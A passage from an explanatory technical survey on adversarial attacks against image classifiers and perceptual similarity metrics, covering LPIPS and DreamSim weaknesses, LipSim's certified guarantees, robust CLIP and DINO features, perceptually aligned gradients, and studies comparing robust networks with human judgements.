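In a second test, the attack minimised LPIPS directly. The LPIPS distance needed to fool an l-infinity-trained network fell by about a third when the attack could use flow as well as noise. However, Jordan and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the pictures, so the attack might be exploiting flaws in LPIPS rather than making changes that are harder for people to see.

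### Can an attacker fool the distance?

LPIPS uses a classifier's features, which small changes to the pixels can disturb. The appliedAI institute tested whether this makes LPIPS unsuitable for comparing l-infinity and Wasserstein attacks. It attacked a VGG classifier and measured the LPIPS distance between the adversarial images and their originals. For comparison, it took the perturbation made for one image and added it to another, which rarely fools the classifier. If LPIPS responded only to visible change, both sets should have had similar distances.

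With l-infinity PGD, the two sets of distances were far apart when LPIPS used VGG features but almost the same when it used AlexNet features. With Wasserstein attacks, the distances differed under all three feature networks, so switching networks didn't solve the problem. At a very small Wasserstein budget, the LPIPS distance to the originals was even smaller for the adversarial images than for the comparison images, so the bias can go in either direction. The institute concluded that LPIPS isn't a fair way to compare the two kinds of attack and that surveys of people are still necessary.

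A weakness of the experiment is that a perturbation made for one picture may be more or less visible in another. This matters especially for Wasserstein attacks, which move intensity from pixels that contain it. In another picture, the same changes may fall on dark or bright pixels and be partly clipped. Many of the adversarial images with high LPIPS distances also had plainly visible changes, so those high distances were at least partly justified.

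Direct attacks give clearer evidence. DreamSim is a newer perceptual distance that combines the features of three large vision networks. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested it on NIGHTS, a collection of image triples in which people chose which of two pictures was more similar to a reference. DreamSim matched people's choices 96.2% of the time. When an attacker could change the reference image by an l2 distance of 1, the match rate fell to 16.7%, and at a distance of 2 it fell to 0.9%. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an l2 change of 1 averages about two-thirds of a step per value on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. A separate attack of this size raised the DreamSim distance between an image and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6 on average, as large as the distance between pictures of different things.

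### A perceptual distance with a guarantee

Ghazanfari and colleagues responded with LipSim, which uses a feature network f that is 1-Lipschitz in the l2 norm and produces features of length 1. The distance between two images is

$$d(x_1,x_2) = 1 - f(x_1)\cdot f(x_2).$$

If an attacker adds δ to the first image, its features move by at most ‖δ‖₂. The features of the second image have length 1, so the dot product, and therefore the distance, also changes by at most ‖δ‖₂, a limit that DreamSim does not have.

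The same reasoning certifies a choice between two pictures, a and b. The attacker has to close the gap M between their distances from the reference x. Changing x alters this gap by

$$\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)\cdot\big(f(a)-f(b)\big) \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2\,\|f(a)-f(b)\|_2 ,$$

so the choice stays the same for every change smaller than M/‖f(a) − f(b)‖₂. With a gap of 0.1 and features 0.5 apart, for example, the certified radius is 0.2.

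LipSim first learns to imitate DreamSim's features on ImageNet, then trains on NIGHTS with a loss that rewards large gaps. The "margin" in the table is the target gap in this training.

| Training margin | Agreement with people | Certified at l2 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

Under attack, LipSim keeps much more of its agreement than DreamSim, with 79.8% at an l2 distance of 1 and 61.8% at 3. But without an attack, its agreement is more than ten points lower than DreamSim's, and its guarantees cover only tiny changes. On a 224 by 224 image, an l2 radius of 36/255 covers all l-infinity changes only up to about a tenth of a brightness step.

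The certificate also depends on a pixel norm, which the perceptual distance was meant to replace. LipSim must assign a small distance to any two images that are close in l2, even if a small but important detail makes them look different to people, so it cannot correct this failing of the pixel norm. It can correct the opposite failing by assigning a small distance to images that look alike but are far apart in l2, such as a photograph and a slightly shifted copy.

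### L-infinity training can improve perceptual distances

Pixel norms can also help to build a better perceptual distance. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) retrained two kinds of network against l-infinity attacks of up to 4/255: CLIP, which matches images with text, and DINO, which learns from images without labels. One of their methods, FARE, keeps the features of an attacked image close to the original network's features for the clean image. This training used no human judgements. The researchers then measured how often the features agreed with people's choices, using NIGHTS and the patch dataset behind LPIPS.

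| Feature network | NIGHTS | NIGHTS under attack, l-infinity 4/255 | LPIPS patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| Same, after FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 0.0% | 65.6% |
| Same, after FARE | 87.2% | 65.4% | 73.2% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% |
| Same, after FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% |

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but here it improved the networks' agreement with people on such images in every case. The retrained networks also resisted l2 attacks, which their training had not included. When the distances were used to detect explicit pictures by their similarity to known ones, the distance from a robust CLIP network kept 75% accuracy under l-infinity attacks of 8/255, while the others fell below 40%.

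So adversarial training with a norm that matches human vision poorly can still move a network's features closer to human judgements. The network's gradients give one clue to why. If a program changes a picture's pixels to raise an ordinary network's score for "dog", the picture usually just becomes grainy. Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2019 that with an adversarially trained network, the picture starts to look like a dog. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients.

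Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that perceptually aligned gradients also arise under randomised smoothing, so they aren't specific to l-infinity training. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse by training networks directly to have such gradients, and the networks became substantially more robust.

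A likely explanation is that an attacker with a small budget can easily reverse faint patterns, so adversarial training teaches the network not to rely on them. The network is left with features that have enough contrast to survive the attack, which people can also see. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) describes the effect geometrically: the gradients of robust networks tend to follow directions in which natural images vary, while those of ordinary networks have spikes that point away from natural images. For this reason, it uses adversarially trained networks to define its perceptual distance.

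*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared networks' gradients with independent estimates of the direction in which an image becomes more natural. The gradients aligned best with these estimates in moderately robust networks and poorly in networks with very little or very much robustness. On small ImageNet pictures, excessively robust networks lost both accuracy and alignment. This fits the evidence from handwritten digits that training with large perturbation budgets makes a network ignore changes that people can see.

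### How large is the set of images that a network calls a cat?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a different geometric account. They consider all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample it, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. Then they estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, using the participation ratio,

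$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. CLIP shows a similar gap at full resolution, with more than 135,000 dimensions compared with about 20 for real photographs. CLIP's figure is roughly the same for a string of meaningless letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

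A set that spreads in nearly every direction comes close to every image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images with D values. Its expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2 ,$$

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent and so can't reach towards the image. Each adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. At CIFAR-10's size, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

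If the account is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and these sets should lie farther from random images. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the l-infinity leaderboard and its ordinary baseline. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still about 25 times the ratio for real photographs. Most samples looked like noise, but in a network with 71% robust accuracy, the three lowest-dimensional classes (participation ratios between 80 and 140) gave recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

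The two tests are less independent than they appear. An ordinary network becomes confident about random noise after only a small change, so its samples remain mostly noise, which varies in every direction. A robust network needs a larger change, which replaces more of the noise with features of the class. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect the size of the change, which depends on robustness. The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, because their confidence on real test images they classify correctly is typically only 60% to 70%.

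A stronger test would reduce the dimension directly and check whether robustness improves. Ganz and colleagues ran a similar test with gradients. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension, so the results support a link between dimension and robustness but do not show which causes the other.

### Where robust networks and people disagree

Several studies have found that robust networks resemble biological vision more than ordinary ones do. Pictures designed to change a robust network's response also affect people's judgements and the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. In 2020, Golan and colleagues created images on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed, and people's judgements tended to match the robust network's.

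Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, instead compared robust networks with one another. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that divided four leading ImageNet networks, all trained at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. One network classified a given picture as, for example, a lion, and another classified it as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

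Each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to divide it from another network. The two networks always gave opposite answers on these pictures, so every human choice matched exactly one of them and their average had to be about 50%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The results show that none of the four networks was consistently closer to people than the others, and that the networks could give different answers on pictures that people found fairly easy to classify.

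Seventeen other robust networks provide a fairer test because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks were a little over halfway from chance to human agreement. The pictures were designed to be difficult for robust networks, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.
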